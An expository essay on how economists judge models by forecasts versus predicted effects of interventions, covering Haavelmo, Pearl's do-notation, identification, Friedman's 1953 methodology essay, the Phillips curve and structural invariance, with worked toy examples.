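# Prediction and intervention as goals of economic models

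## Forecasting an outcome and forecasting the effect of an action

An economic model is a simplified account of how part of an economy works, usually a set of equations linking quantities such as prices, incomes and sales. Economists use models to forecast outcomes, such as what inflation will be next year or how many toys a shop will sell in December. They also use them to estimate the effects of actions, such as what inflation would be if the central bank raised its interest rate or how many toys the shop would sell if it doubled its advertising. Since the 1940s, economists have disagreed about which of these uses should decide whether a model is good. The disagreement matters in practice because a model that forecasts well can still lead to bad advice.

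In a 1941 note to a funder, Jakob Marschak contrasted the "meteorological" problem of predicting events that nobody controls with the "engineering" problem of estimating what a given government policy will do. He warned that regression coefficients, the slopes of lines fitted to data, are "often numerically quite different" in the two cases. Bjerkholt (2010) reproduces the note in *The "Meteorological" and the "Engineering" Type of Econometric Inference*. From 1943 Marschak directed research at the Cowles Commission, the Chicago group where much of modern econometrics (the statistical study of economic relationships) took shape. His colleague Trygve Haavelmo preferred to speak of an astronomer, who can only watch, and a planner, who can change things.

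### The basic terms in one example

*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) mentions the kind of firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign with holiday sales that might have happened anyway. In a simple model of such a firm, D is the demand the firm expects, A is the advertising it buys and S is its sales. The marketing department buys one unit of advertising for each unit of demand it expects, so A = D. Shoppers come because it is December, and the firm makes three sales for each unit of expected demand, so S = 3D.

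These two equations are a model of the firm. Econometricians often use "model" more broadly. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018) defines a model as all the assumptions an analyst makes about the process that generates the data, including how the data were collected and measured. The equation A = D is also a simple policy rule, which is a systematic way of setting an instrument in response to conditions.

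A forecast is a statement about what will happen, given what the forecaster has observed and assuming that policymakers keep making decisions as they have in the past. For example, an analyst who hears that the firm has booked 12 units of advertising for next December can forecast sales of 36.

An intervention is an action that sets a variable from outside and overrides whatever normally determines it. A new manager intervenes on advertising by abandoning the rule and ordering 13 units, whatever the marketing department expects. A forecast of the intervention's effect predicts how sales under the manager's order will differ from sales without it.

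A retrospective counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened if a past action had been different. Suppose the firm bought 12 units last December and sold 36, and we want to know how many it would have sold had it bought 13. We have more information for answering this than for the same question about next December, because it concerns the demand that actually occurred. A policy counterfactual is a statement of what would happen, or would have happened, under a policy other than the actual one.

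### Seeing a variable and setting it

Suppose the analyst doesn't know the two equations and has only the firm's records of advertising and sales. Because both follow demand, every December lies exactly on the line S = 3A. A regression of sales on advertising gives a slope of 3 with no error, and the line will forecast sales perfectly as long as the firm keeps to its rule. But if the manager buys one extra unit of advertising, demand doesn't change and sales stay at 3D, so the effect of the extra unit is zero even though the slope is 3.

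The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps these two numbers apart. With E for the expected, or average, value, the model of the firm gives

E(S | A = a) = 3a, but E(S | do(A = a)) = 3E(D).

The expression on the left is average sales in Decembers when the analyst sees advertising at the level a. The one with "do" is average sales when somebody sets advertising at a. If demand averages 10, an analyst who sees 12 units of advertising should expect sales of 36, while a manager who orders 12 units should expect 30. The analyst's forecast is higher because advertising of 12 under the old rule is a sign of above-average demand, which it isn't when the manager orders it.

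To work out the "do" expression, the analyst replaces the equation that normally determines advertising, A = D, with A = a, leaves the sales equation alone and solves. In *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (2014), Pearl traces this procedure to a 1943 paper in which Haavelmo imagined a government that holds national income at a chosen level by adjusting its own spending. Haavelmo changed the equation for income and kept those for consumption and investment. Hünermund and Bareinboim recall in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) that Robert Strotz and Herman Wold later described the step as "wiping out" an equation. For a retrospective question, the analyst first uses what happened to work out the background conditions. Sales of 36 mean that demand last December was 12. With D held at 12 and A set to 13, sales would still have been 36.

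The procedure requires a complete description of the action. If the manager pays for the extra advertising by dismissing shop assistants, sales may well fall, and an estimate of the effect of advertising alone will be misleading. Pearl treats the question as badly posed because it names one variable when the policy changes several. This is logically sound, but the policymaker must still foresee the side effects.

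The difference between observing a variable and setting it does not depend on the numbers in the example. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof for a version with yes-or-no variables, in which a hidden cause is present with probability p and switches on both X and Y. Observing that X is on makes it certain that Y is on, but switching X on by hand leaves the probability that Y is on at p.

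Forecasts based on observed outcomes can also understate the effect of acting. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, give the example of a hypothetical coffee market in which the price averages $5 and households buy 10 units on average. Someone who observes a price of $7 should expect purchases of 9.66 units, but a government that imposes a price of $7 should expect 6.40. In the ordinary market, a high price is partly the result of strong demand, which offsets most of the price's effect on purchases. An official who estimated the effect of a price control from past prices would therefore badly underestimate it.

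Balke and Pearl make the same point about taxes and interest rates. Past governments set taxes in response to the state of the economy, so past tax rates provide information about the economy, just as advertising provides information about demand. A new decision to change the tax rate provides no such information. This reasoning doesn't require people to behave differently after the policy changes, and the toy firm's customers don't. The Lucas critique, which starts from the fact that people do adapt to new policies, is a separate difficulty.

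### Two structures behind the same data

In the example so far, sales follow demand, but the analyst can't assume this from the firm's records. The marketing department might still set A = D while shoppers come only because they have seen the advertisements, so that S = 3A. The records for every December would then be exactly the same as if sales followed demand.

| Question | If S = 3D | If S = 3A |
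|---|---|---|
| The firm follows its rule and books 12 units. What will it sell? | 36 | 36 |
| A manager sets advertising at 12 when demand averages 10. What will the firm sell on average? | 30 | 36 |
| What does one more unit of advertising add to sales? | 0 | 3 |
| Last December the firm bought 12 units and sold 36. What would it have sold had it bought 13? | 36 | 39 |

The two accounts forecast sales equally well, and data from more Decembers would not change that. But they imply opposite decisions. If S = 3D, advertising does not affect sales and the firm should stop buying it. If S = 3A, the firm should buy more as long as three extra sales earn more than a unit of advertising costs. Adding a measure of expected demand to the regression would not show which account is right, because D and A always move together.

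Economists call an equation such as S = 3D or S = 3A a structural relationship when they offer it as an account of how shoppers behave. Such an equation describes how one part of the economy works and is meant to hold when other parts change. The degree to which it does hold is called its invariance or, in older usage, its autonomy. In a 1954 talk, published posthumously as *Structural Models and Econometrics* (2015), Haavelmo described a structural relation as one that is valid under specified conditions that somebody could conceivably reproduce in an experiment. On this view, the coefficient 3 in S = 3A is a claim about what would happen to sales if someone fixed advertising at various levels.

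This distinction has long caused misunderstandings. Pearl recounts a 1992 exchange in which the economist Arthur Goldberger read such a coefficient as describing the average outcome "if x were fixed", and the statistician Nanny Wermuth objected that the coefficient does not match the averages in the data. Both were right, because Goldberger meant the average outcome when someone sets x to a value, while Wermuth meant the average among cases where x is observed to have that value.

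The reduced form is the set of equations that give outcomes directly from known variables, without separating the behaviour that produced them. For the toy firm, the known variable is D. If S = 3D, the reduced form is A = D and S = 3D. If S = 3A, substituting D for A gives the same two equations. Both structures therefore have the same reduced form and forecast equally well. Wolfson, in *Points of View, Scientific Theories and Econometric Models* (1970, online 2022), concluded more generally that structural forms that share a reduced form are empirically equivalent, and that an economist who picks one of them does so on prior grounds. Many economists now use "reduced form" for any study that estimates an effect, often from an experiment or something close to one, without a full model of behaviour.

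A quantity is identified when the data and stated assumptions fix a unique value for it. The standard treatment is *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans 1949), which sets aside the problem of small samples by assuming unlimited data. In its example, an economist observes only the prices and quantities in a market. Combining the true demand and supply equations, with twice as much weight on demand, gives an equation that can pass for the demand equation. A different combination can pass for the supply equation. Every observation that fits the true equations also fits these combinations. If the combinations slope the right way and the economist assumes nothing more about the random shocks, no amount of data can distinguish them from the true equations.

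Koopmans then adds rainfall, which affects how much farmers supply but has no direct influence on what buyers want. Mixing any of the supply equation into the demand equation now brings in rainfall, so the mixture can't be mistaken for the true demand equation. The demand equation is therefore identified. The supply equation is not, because a mixture of the two can still pass for it. The result holds only if rainfall does affect supply and does not directly affect demand. The second condition comes from economic knowledge about buyers and farmers. Koopmans insisted that inference about behaviour is always conditional on the model in this way.

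The toy firm needs something that, like rain in the earlier example, varies independently of demand. Suppose a television station gives away free slots by lottery, so that advertising is now D plus the number of slots the firm wins. Winning would leave sales unchanged if they depend only on demand, but each free slot would add three sales if they depend on advertising. A few years of lotteries would show which is true, while even a century of the old records could not, because advertising always matched demand in them.

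eBay ran something close to this lottery. Spending on search advertising rises with clicks, and many of the people who click on an eBay advertisement were on their way to eBay already, so an intention to buy drives both spending and sales. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, first estimated the return on this advertising by ordinary regression and got more than 4,100 percent, or more than 1,400 percent after controlling for time and place. They then used an experiment in which eBay stopped bidding on search terms that did not contain its own name, for a random 30 percent of its US traffic, over 60 days. The return came out at −63 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −124 to −3. The advertisements did bring in new users and prompted purchases by people who seldom bought, so the true structure lay somewhere between S = 3D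 and S = 3A. But frequent customers, who would have come anyway, accounted for most of the spending. The controls had cut the regression estimate by about two thirds and still left it with the wrong sign.

### What the dispute is about

Saying what sales will be if the manager orders 13 units is also a prediction, so this is not a dispute between prediction and causation. Tjalling Koopmans acknowledged in 1945, in a passage that Bjerkholt quotes, that the policy use of estimates is "again one of prediction", though of a different type, because the policy alters one or more of the relationships that governed the past. The philosopher James Woodward, whom Hünermund and Bareinboim cite, defines causal knowledge as knowledge useful for "a very specific kind of prediction problem", the problem facing someone who is about to act.

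Both sides agree that good models predict, but they disagree about which predictions should count when judging a model and under what conditions those predictions must hold. Some economists judge a model by its forecasts, which must hold while policymakers carry on as before. A great advantage of this approach is that every new quarter's figures provide a test. Others judge a model by its predictions of an action's effects, which must hold when someone replaces one of the model's relationships with a decision. Tests of these predictions are scarcer because an economy runs under one policy at a time. Many economists take a middle position and treat a good forecasting record as evidence, of uncertain strength, that a model also predicts effects correctly.

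The advertising example rules out only the strongest version of the claim, that accurate forecasts guarantee correct predictions of an action's effects. The example is contrived because advertising always moves with demand, whereas in real data the two usually diverge at times. It also shows that a poor forecasting record does not by itself mean a model is wrong about policy. A manager who knows that S = 3D knows that extra advertising will not change sales, but may still be unable to forecast next December's sales because future demand is unknown.

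People often confuse this argument with another one, about whether science aims at truth and explanation or only at successful prediction. Hausman (2023), in *An Introduction to Philosophy of Science*, calls the two sides realists and instrumentalists. Instrumentalists hold that theories are tools, to be judged by how well they work and not by whether they are true. Settling that argument would not settle the one about models. A manager with no interest in truth still has to know whether sales follow demand or advertising before deciding how much to spend on advertising, and a realist can also want forecasts. Milton Friedman, who made the best-known case in economics for judging theories by their predictions, was an instrumentalist on Hausman's reading, and the predictions he wanted from science were conditional ones, about what will happen if people take certain actions.

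## Friedman's case for judging theories by their predictions

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argued that economists should judge a theory by whether its predictions come true and should not reject one because its assumptions are unrealistic. Picchio, in *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered*, quotes Daniel Hausman's estimate that Friedman's essay is the only one on method that many, perhaps most, economists have read. The essay grew out of a dispute in the 1940s. Economic theory held that a firm expands until the cost of making one more unit equals the revenue from selling it. Critics such as Richard Lester surveyed businessmen about their decisions and got answers that did not fit the theory. Friedman thought the answers hardly mattered, because asking businessmen to explain their decisions tests a theory about as well as asking people in their eighties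 why they have lived so long. Hausman (1998), in *Problems with Realism in Economics*, reports Lee Hansen's view that many young economists of the 1950s found this view "liberating".

### The argument of the essay

Friedman holds that the goal of science is to develop theories that correctly predict things nobody has yet observed. In his view, economists test a theory by comparing its predictions with experience, and they reject it if the predictions fail often, or more often than those of a rival. Confidence in a theory grows as it survives more comparisons, though no amount of evidence proves it. Friedman also requires that a relevant test concern "the class of phenomena the hypothesis is designed to explain", a restriction his critics later attacked. Under this restriction, being wrong about what businessmen think doesn't count against a theory of prices.

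Friedman's next premise is that every theory leaves out nearly everything. A complete account of the wheat market would include the colour of each trader's eyes and the chemistry of the soil, and nobody could use it. An important theory explains a lot with a few factors, so its assumptions must be false as descriptions. Economists should therefore ask whether the assumptions are close enough to the truth for their purpose. Friedman holds that they can find out only by seeing whether the theory predicts well enough, which would make testing the assumptions the same as testing the predictions.

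Friedman illustrates this with the law of falling bodies. A body that falls for t seconds in a vacuum covers s = ½gt² feet, where g is about 32, so a ball dropped from a 64-foot roof should land after two seconds. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, and Friedman calls it foolish to ask whether that is close enough to zero to count as a vacuum without saying what is falling. The formula is very nearly right for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but very wrong for a feather. How accurate the formula must be depends on how accurate the best rival theory is, and on whether a more accurate theory would be worth the extra effort of using it.

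Friedman then proposes a theory that leaves position themselves on a tree as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as it could, knew the relevant physics and could move instantly to any free spot. The theory correctly implies that leaves are usually denser on the south side, and less so where something shades that side. Friedman doesn't consider it a problem that leaves can't think, because the theory requires only that they end up where they would if they could. Similarly, one could predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he plays as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls and could solve them in his head. We trust this assumption because he would not be an expert unless he somehow reached much the same results.

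Friedman applies the same reasoning to firms, which he says behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and chose whatever brought the highest expected return. He argues that firms that fall far short of this lose money and disappear, so the survivors will look like maximisers whether they calculate or follow habit. He also argues that economists have used the hypothesis for decades without facts contradicting it, though he concedes that this record is scattered through articles and memorandums and is very hard to document. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg, cited by Picchio, objects that Friedman takes the theory's predictive success for granted, when critics complained about its assumptions because they thought it predicted badly. The objection is fair, because Friedman makes predictive success the only test of a theory and then does not set out the record.

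### What Friedman meant by prediction

Friedman's idea of prediction was broader than forecasting. He wanted economics to predict "the consequences of any change in circumstances", and he wrote that every policy conclusion rests on a prediction about the effects of doing one thing instead of another. He thought that most disagreement about policy among disinterested people comes from different predictions rather than different values. His example is the minimum wage, where both sides want everyone to earn a living wage but disagree about the effects of the intervention. Supporters predict that a legal minimum will raise low wages without a matching loss of jobs, and opponents predict that the lost jobs will leave more people poor.

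Friedman also counted statements about the past as predictions. If a theory implies that something must have happened in 1906, and a search of the records confirms it, the theory has made a successful prediction. He therefore used "prediction" to cover forecasts, the effects of actions and unknown facts of history, and he applied one standard to all of them.

Friedman knew that a model can be right about one intervention and wrong about another. Under perfect competition, many firms sell an identical product and none of them can influence its price. Friedman ventured that an economist who treated American cigarette makers this way would get the effect of a higher cigarette tax on retail prices broadly right. But the same assumption would have led to a wrong prediction about price control in the Second World War. Costs must have risen during the war while the government held prices down, so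 perfect competitors would have produced fewer cigarettes. The firms actually kept to the legal prices and produced many more. Friedman attributed this to each firm's desire to keep its market share and the value of its brand, especially as the wartime tax on excess profits shifted much of the cost to the government.

For Friedman, a hypothesis consists of a model and rules about where it applies. He thought nobody could write these rules out completely, and that scientists learn by experience which features of a new case they may ignore. But he also said that people would doubtless have seen in advance that the competitive model would fail under price control. Since the model had no record on price control, they would have had to know something about cigarette firms, such as how much a brand was worth to them.

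A single standard for all predictions faces another difficulty when two accounts fit the same records equally well, as they did for the toy firm. Friedman saw that this problem is general, since the number of facts is finite and the number of possible hypotheses is infinite, so many hypotheses will always fit the facts. For example, if a tax raises a price by exactly its own amount, the market may be competitive with a flat supply curve, or it may be a monopoly facing a demand curve of a particular shape. He regarded the identification problem that Koopmans and others at the Cowles Commission had studied as a special case. He wrote that the choice among hypotheses that fit equally well "must to some extent be arbitrary", though simplicity and fruitfulness can guide it.

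An arbitrary choice between S = 3D and S = 3A does no harm to someone forecasting the toy firm's sales, but it can cost the manager a lot of money. Simplicity doesn't settle the choice, because the two equations are equally simple. The wrong equation does fail by Friedman's standard, because it falsely predicts what happens when the manager overrides the advertising rule. But the failure shows up only after somebody has overridden the rule or run an experiment.

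Friedman's favourite evidence was the history of inflations, which he thought showed, as dramatically as any experiment could, that a large and rapid increase in the quantity of money comes with a large rise in prices. He complained that each new inflation revived the argument that prices had risen for other reasons and had caused the money supply to grow. His opponents were disputing the direction of causation, which a close match between money and prices cannot by itself establish.

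Hausman finds the same ambiguity in instrumentalism generally. A barometer and a hammer are both instruments, but a barometer helps us anticipate the weather, while a hammer lets us change something. Someone who wants theories to be good tools has to say which kind, because passive prediction requires stable correlations and control requires knowledge of causes. Hausman thinks Friedman plainly wanted control and was therefore committed to a search for causes, regardless of what he wrote about the aims of science.

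### Did Friedman care whether theories are true?

According to Picchio, the reading of Friedman as an instrumentalist began with Ernest Nagel's comments at a 1963 conference session. Lawrence Boland took the same view in 1979 and Bruce Caldwell in 1980. Boland meant it as praise, and he and William Frazer later defended instrumentalism as logically sound. Much in Friedman's essay supports this reading. He names prediction as the ultimate goal and tends to put "explain" in quotation marks, as if science could not explain anything. Hausman adds that Friedman's instrumentalism was unusually narrow. Most instrumentalists would count any false implication about something observable against a theory, whereas Friedman counted only those about the phenomena that interest economists.

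Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, argues the opposite. He describes Friedman as a causal realist, someone who thinks science should discover the true causal mechanisms beneath what we observe. Hoover's best evidence comes from Friedman's work with Anna Schwartz on money and business cycles. They imagined finding that the output of dressmakers' pins had risen and fallen ahead of general business for ninety years, with correlations as good as anyone could wish. They wrote that no such finding would persuade them to adopt "a pin theory of the cycle". Pins are too small a part of the economy to have such large effects. We can also think of ways a change in the quantity of money would affect spending, but of no way a change in the output of pins would. These are reasons to doubt the pin theory's assumptions, since in their example the theory fits the facts.

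Friedman and Schwartz also argued that the American economy might not have collapsed so deeply in the early 1930s if Benjamin Strong, the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had not died in 1928. As Hoover points out, that claim makes sense only if there is a causal structure that would have produced a different outcome from a different start. Friedman disliked the word "cause". Hoover found it or its relatives only nine times in the 814 pages of the pair's monetary history, including four in reports of the views of Federal Reserve officials. But Friedman and Schwartz wrote throughout the book that money "produces", "influences" and "affects" things. Friedman told an interviewer that talk of causes leads to an infinite regress, because every cause has causes of its own. Tracing the effects of a given change avoids this problem and is what a policymaker needs.

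This evidence is convincing about how Friedman worked but weaker as a guide to the essay. Hoover postulates that Friedman's method was that of the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall, and reads the essay in that light. Friedman preferred a different theory of leaves, in which they simply grow more thickly where there is more sun, because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests. Hoover emphasizes this choice and interprets it as a preference for real mechanisms, but Friedman expressly denied that the theory's more realistic assumptions had anything to do with it.

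The essay may be inconsistent. Friedman treats assumptions much more favourably in the fourth part than in the second and third. Picchio reports an explanation from Daniel Hammond's archival research, which found that Friedman added the fourth part to a second draft, around 1952, after Arthur Burns and George Stigler had criticised the first. This difference matters little for the choice between forecasting and policy advice, because Friedman wanted to know the effects of actions in either case.

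### Looking under the hood

The objection that matters most for policy comes from Hausman, in *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992, online 2012). Picchio sets out the reasoning it attacks in three steps: the goal of a theory is to predict a certain class of phenomena; therefore only data about those phenomena bear on whether to accept it; therefore data about anything else, including whether its assumptions are true, are irrelevant. Hausman accepts the goal for the sake of argument but denies that the second step follows. A person buying a used car wants one that will run safely, cheaply and comfortably, and can get useful evidence about that by looking under the hood as well as by taking a road test.

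Hausman makes the same point with a computer program that does calculations. If we want only correct answers and could check every calculation the program will ever do, we would have no reason to study how it works. We can't check them all, so we study its method, which may reveal that it will go wrong on a particular kind of problem. Similarly, nobody has checked a model's predictions about a new policy. The toy firm's records cover only Decembers in which advertising followed expected demand, so a manager about to break that rule has good reason to find out whether shoppers ever see the advertisements.

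Friedman's tree is an example of this. Friedman wrote that the kind of tree and the soil probably set the limits within which his theory of leaves works, and that the leaves' inability to move is irrelevant. But if someone built a high wall on the tree's south side in August, leaves that could move would shift to the sunny parts within the day, while real leaves would stay where they were until they fell. The theory would predict well as long as the light changed slowly and fail as soon as someone changed it abruptly. We can foresee that failure because we know the assumption that leaves can move is false. The argument from the survival of firms has the same limit. Survival shows that a firm's habits suited the conditions it has been through, but a firm that has prospered by adding a fixed margin to its costs may respond to a new kind of tax quite differently from one that calculates its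 best price.

Friedman could draw a good reply from the fourth part of his essay, where he allows that assumptions can supply indirect evidence. If a theory has worked for one class of phenomena, we may trust it somewhat more for another, depending on how closely related we think the two are. His example is a theory of how a few large producers coordinate their prices. If the theory predicts those prices, we can be more confident, though not certain, that it will also predict whether prosecutors will find letters proving a conspiracy.

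A defender of Friedman could add that a car buyer who opens the hood has to know that a frayed belt matters and a dirty engine cover does not, and that mechanics learned this from how earlier cars ran. Economists likewise learned from the success and failure of past predictions that a firm's costs affect its prices and that its owner's eye colour doesn't. On this view, inspecting a theory's parts is a way of using the record of other predictions to judge the current case.

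Under this reply, predictions remain the final test of a theory, but Hausman gets nearly everything he asked for, because we can learn something about how a theory will perform by examining its assumptions. Someone considering an untried policy has to decide before the predictions about it can be tested. Friedman's position is still a useful warning to critics that pointing out a false assumption is not enough. They should also be able to say which prediction it will make wrong, and in what circumstances.

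Reiss (2012), in *Idealization and the Aims of Economics*, defends a version of instrumentalism that drops Friedman's narrow view of what theories are for and counts usefulness for policy among a model's aims. He notes that all models are false, which he thinks is hard to reconcile with aiming for truth, even partial or approximate truth. He prefers usefulness as the aim for three reasons: truth adds nothing once a model is useful, there is "something disturbing" about the causal structure that realists want to uncover, and economists do better to pursue aims they can achieve than aims they can't.

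Reiss includes policy among the uses of a model, so he avoids the charge that instrumentalists settle for models that, like barometers, predict an outcome but can't be used to change it. But it is hard to know that a model is useful for policy before anyone has acted on it. If experiments have already tested the action in similar conditions, their results may be enough. If nobody has tried it, the policymaker has to rely on some belief about what causes the outcome, and it matters a good deal whether that belief is true. Picchio expects sceptics about causal explanation, such as Reiss, not to be persuaded by general arguments of this kind, and offers them a case from Friedman's own work.

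### The Phillips curve and the 1968 address

In 1958 A. W. Phillips published a study of British unemployment and wages from 1861 to 1957, showing that money wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for the United States, with price inflation in place of wage growth, and captioned it as a "menu of choice" between unemployment and stable prices. This observed link between lower unemployment and higher inflation is called the Phillips curve. According to the usual history, economists of the 1960s concluded that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted more inflation.

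Friedman denied this in his 1968 presidential address to the American Economic Association, in an argument that Picchio quotes at length. Suppose prices have been stable, people expect them to stay so, and the central bank starts to expand the money supply faster. Spending rises. Firms can sell more, and their prices rise before wages do, so labour becomes cheaper for them and they want more of it. Workers still judge wages by the old prices, so they think they are being offered a better deal and take jobs or work longer hours. Unemployment falls. Then workers notice that prices have risen and ask for higher wages. Labour stops being cheap, and unemployment climbs back to what Friedman called its natural level while inflation continues. He thought the initial effects would last two to five years.

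A small invented example makes the mechanism easier to see. Say that unemployment is 5 percent whenever inflation matches what people expected, and that each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by one point:

unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation).

As long as people expect stable prices, expected inflation is zero, and the data lie exactly on the line "unemployment = 5 − inflation". An official who treats the points on this line as policy options may choose 3 percent inflation to get 2 percent unemployment, and at first will get it. Once people expect 3 percent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 percent. Lowering it to 2 percent again would take 6 percent inflation, and that too would work only until people came to expect it. The line forecast well because expected inflation had stayed at zero, and the official's policy raised it.

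In the recession of 1973 to 1975, inflation and unemployment rose together, which the simple curve did not allow for. Picchio cites Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis, who call Friedman's prediction one of the greatest successes by a macroeconomist in forecasting beyond the available data. But oil prices had also jumped, which would have raised inflation and unemployment anyway, so the recession was not a clean test of the prediction. The historian James Forder also thinks there are only murky grounds for the charge that Samuelson and Solow used the curve to recommend inflation. Without such advice, Friedman had less of a mistake to correct.

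Picchio argues that Friedman's attack on the Phillips curve broke the rules of his own essay. An opponent who accepted the essay could have replied that the curve is meant to predict inflation and unemployment, and so far it has. Its assumption that expectations don't adjust to inflation is no doubt unrealistic, but so is the assumption in Friedman's own example that leaves know physics. What workers believe about prices belongs to a different class of phenomena and is irrelevant. And since many causal stories fit the curve equally well, asking which of them explains it is pointless. Picchio concludes that Friedman made progress in economics by ignoring his own advice, and that other economists should ignore it too.

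This argument succeeds as a criticism of the doctrine that many economists took from the essay, but the charge that Friedman contradicted himself is too strong. Friedman asked for predictions about the consequences of any change in circumstances, and a government's decision to keep inflation permanently higher is such a change. His address disputed what the curve implied about inflation and unemployment after that decision, while the curve's good record came from different circumstances. He had also written that a hypothesis includes a statement of the conditions under which it works, and the claim that the curve holds only while inflation surprises people is such a statement.

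In 1968 Friedman could not yet show that his account predicted better, and his essay had dismissed criticism of assumptions that came without evidence of better predictions. Picchio doubts that he would have been willing to stay silent until the figures were available. But the fourth part of the essay says that people may have to judge a hypothesis before anyone can test it properly, and must then rely on whatever indirect evidence they have. Picchio considers this defence and has the imaginary opponent reply that indirect evidence can support a theory but never count against it. Friedman's text does not support this reply, because one of his examples treats indirect evidence as a reason to doubt a theory. He describes a theory of discrimination in employment that assumes employers single-mindedly pursue money, and remarks that sociologists will regard it with more suspicion than economists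 do, because that assumption has been less useful to sociologists on other problems.

Friedman saw no conflict between his 1953 essay and his work on the Phillips curve. In his Nobel lecture of 1977, as Picchio notes, he referred readers to the essay and then used the history of the curve to show that economics is a science like any other. The lecture does contradict the second and third parts of the essay if one reads them alone, as most of the essay's admirers have. Friedman expected the curve to fail while its record was still good. He reached this view by asking what workers had to believe for the relationship to hold, and whether they would go on believing it once prices kept rising.

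## Which economic relationships survive a change of policy

Econometricians began asking in the 1930s which economic relationships would survive a change of policy, long before Friedman raised the question about the Phillips curve. They called relationships that would survive autonomous, or invariant.

In the 1930s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, working for the League of Nations, fitted a system of equations to data on business cycles. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch commented on the results in a memorandum, *Autonomy of Economic Relations* (1938). Frisch called the work perhaps the most important recent advance in the study of business cycles, but he denied that it tested theories of the cycle. Tinbergen had more or less assumed that his fitted equations were of the same kind as the equations of economic theory. Frisch thought that the connection between the two was delicate and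 that nobody had examined it properly.

Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer recount that Frisch explained the difference between "structural" and "confluent" relations to Marschak at a meeting in Oxford in 1936. A confluent relation is a by-product of several structural relations that hold at once. In Wold's summary of Frisch's idea, an autonomous feature of the economy "remains invariant when other things change".

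### Haavelmo's car and the bankers' rule

Haavelmo, Frisch's former assistant, developed the idea in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) by comparing economic relationships to a finding about a car. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road may find a very accurate relationship between how far the driver presses the throttle and the car's top speed. This relationship may be all a driver needs, but it would be a poor way to learn how cars work, and it may break down as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo said that it has little autonomy, because it depends on many other relationships holding at the same time. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have much more autonomy, because each describes one part of the mechanism and still holds when other parts change.

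The throttle relationship is still better than the toy firm's sales line, which failed as soon as a manager set advertising by hand. A driver who presses the pedal gets the speed that the tests predicted unless something else changes, such as the slope of the road. A relationship can therefore survive interventions on its own variables and still fail when other conditions change.

Haavelmo defined autonomy as a matter of degree. Many structures might describe the economy in the situations we can practically conceive of, and a given relationship, such as a particular demand curve, holds in only some of them. The larger the share in which it holds, the more autonomous it is, with more weight given to the more important or credible structures. Haavelmo considered it the main task of economic theory to find relationships that are as autonomous as possible.

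He also explained why economists so often find a simple relationship that fits well and then breaks. A factor has potential influence on an outcome if changing it would change the outcome. It has factual influence in a given set of data only if it varied enough to matter. An economist who fits equations to data will tend to drop a factor that did not vary, since the fit is just as good without it. If the factor later changes, the equation fails. In the invented Phillips curve of the last section, expected inflation had a large potential influence on unemployment but no factual influence as long as everybody expected stable prices.

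Haavelmo's policy example is a simplified version of the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell's theory of interest rates. In the model, people put all their savings in banks, and firms borrow from the banks to invest. A higher interest rate makes people save more and firms borrow less. At the "normal" interest rate, lending equals saving. When banks charge less than that, they lend more than people save, and the extra money pushes up prices.

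Now suppose that for some years the banks follow a rule to protect their reserves. They raise the interest rate whenever lending exceeds saving, and lower it whenever lending falls short. To add some numbers, say that each unit of excess lending raises the price index by 2 points and leads the banks to raise the interest rate by 1 percentage point. In the records of those years, every 1-point rise in the interest rate comes with a 2-point rise in prices:

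change in prices = 2 × change in the interest rate.

Cutting the interest rate would make prices rise faster, because it would encourage borrowing and discourage saving. An official who wanted lower prices might misread this equation as advice to cut the rate, but the equation depends on the banks' rule, which the official would be breaking. The official should instead use the equation that Haavelmo derived by combining the equations for saving, borrowing and prices and leaving out the rule.

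Economists have to decide from general experience which of the two equations would be more stable if somebody acted on it, because the form of the equations doesn't show which one to use. Haavelmo pointed out that a different model, with different assumptions, could support the opposite choice. He called building a system of autonomous relationships "a matter of intuition and factual knowledge; it is an art".

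Leonid Hurwicz, who also worked at the Cowles Commission, made this relativity part of the definition of a structural equation in 1962. He argued that an equation is structural only with respect to a given class of changes, so two economists who have different changes in mind may disagree about which equations are structural and both be right. Haavelmo's banks are an example. The equation linking prices to the interest rate depends only on how prices and the banks respond to excess lending. If people become thriftier, the equation still holds, because the banks go on following their rule. An economist can therefore treat the equation as structural when studying the effects of more thrift, but not when advising the banks to abandon their rule.

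A relationship that has lasted a long time is not necessarily autonomous. Haavelmo noted that how long a relationship lasts depends on which changes happen to occur, while its autonomy depends on which changes it would withstand. For example, the relationship between a car's throttle and its speed would always hold in a country without hills, even though a hill would break it. But if economists find relationships that can withstand the most likely changes, those relationships will also tend to last.

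### When a decision needs structure

If every equation is structural only for some changes, a policymaker needs to know how much structure a particular decision requires. *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman 1999) sets out Marschak's 1953 answer to this question. If a policy has been in force before, and economists can allow for other things that have changed since, they can predict that it will have the same effect again, and the reduced form is enough. If the policy is familiar but its level is new, such as a higher rate of an existing tax, they have to extrapolate from the past relationship. They need structure most for a policy that nobody has tried.

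Marschak's standard case was a new tax on a commodity. Suppose economists have learned from years without a tax that buyers want 22 − P units when they pay a price P, and that producers supply P units when they receive a price P. Without a tax, the price is 11 and people buy 11 units. The government then adds a tax of 20 percent to whatever producers receive. If producers receive P, buyers pay 1.2P, so the market balances when 22 − 1.2P = P. Producers receive 10, buyers pay 12 and sales fall to 10 units. The economists can predict these effects even though nobody has ever observed the tax.

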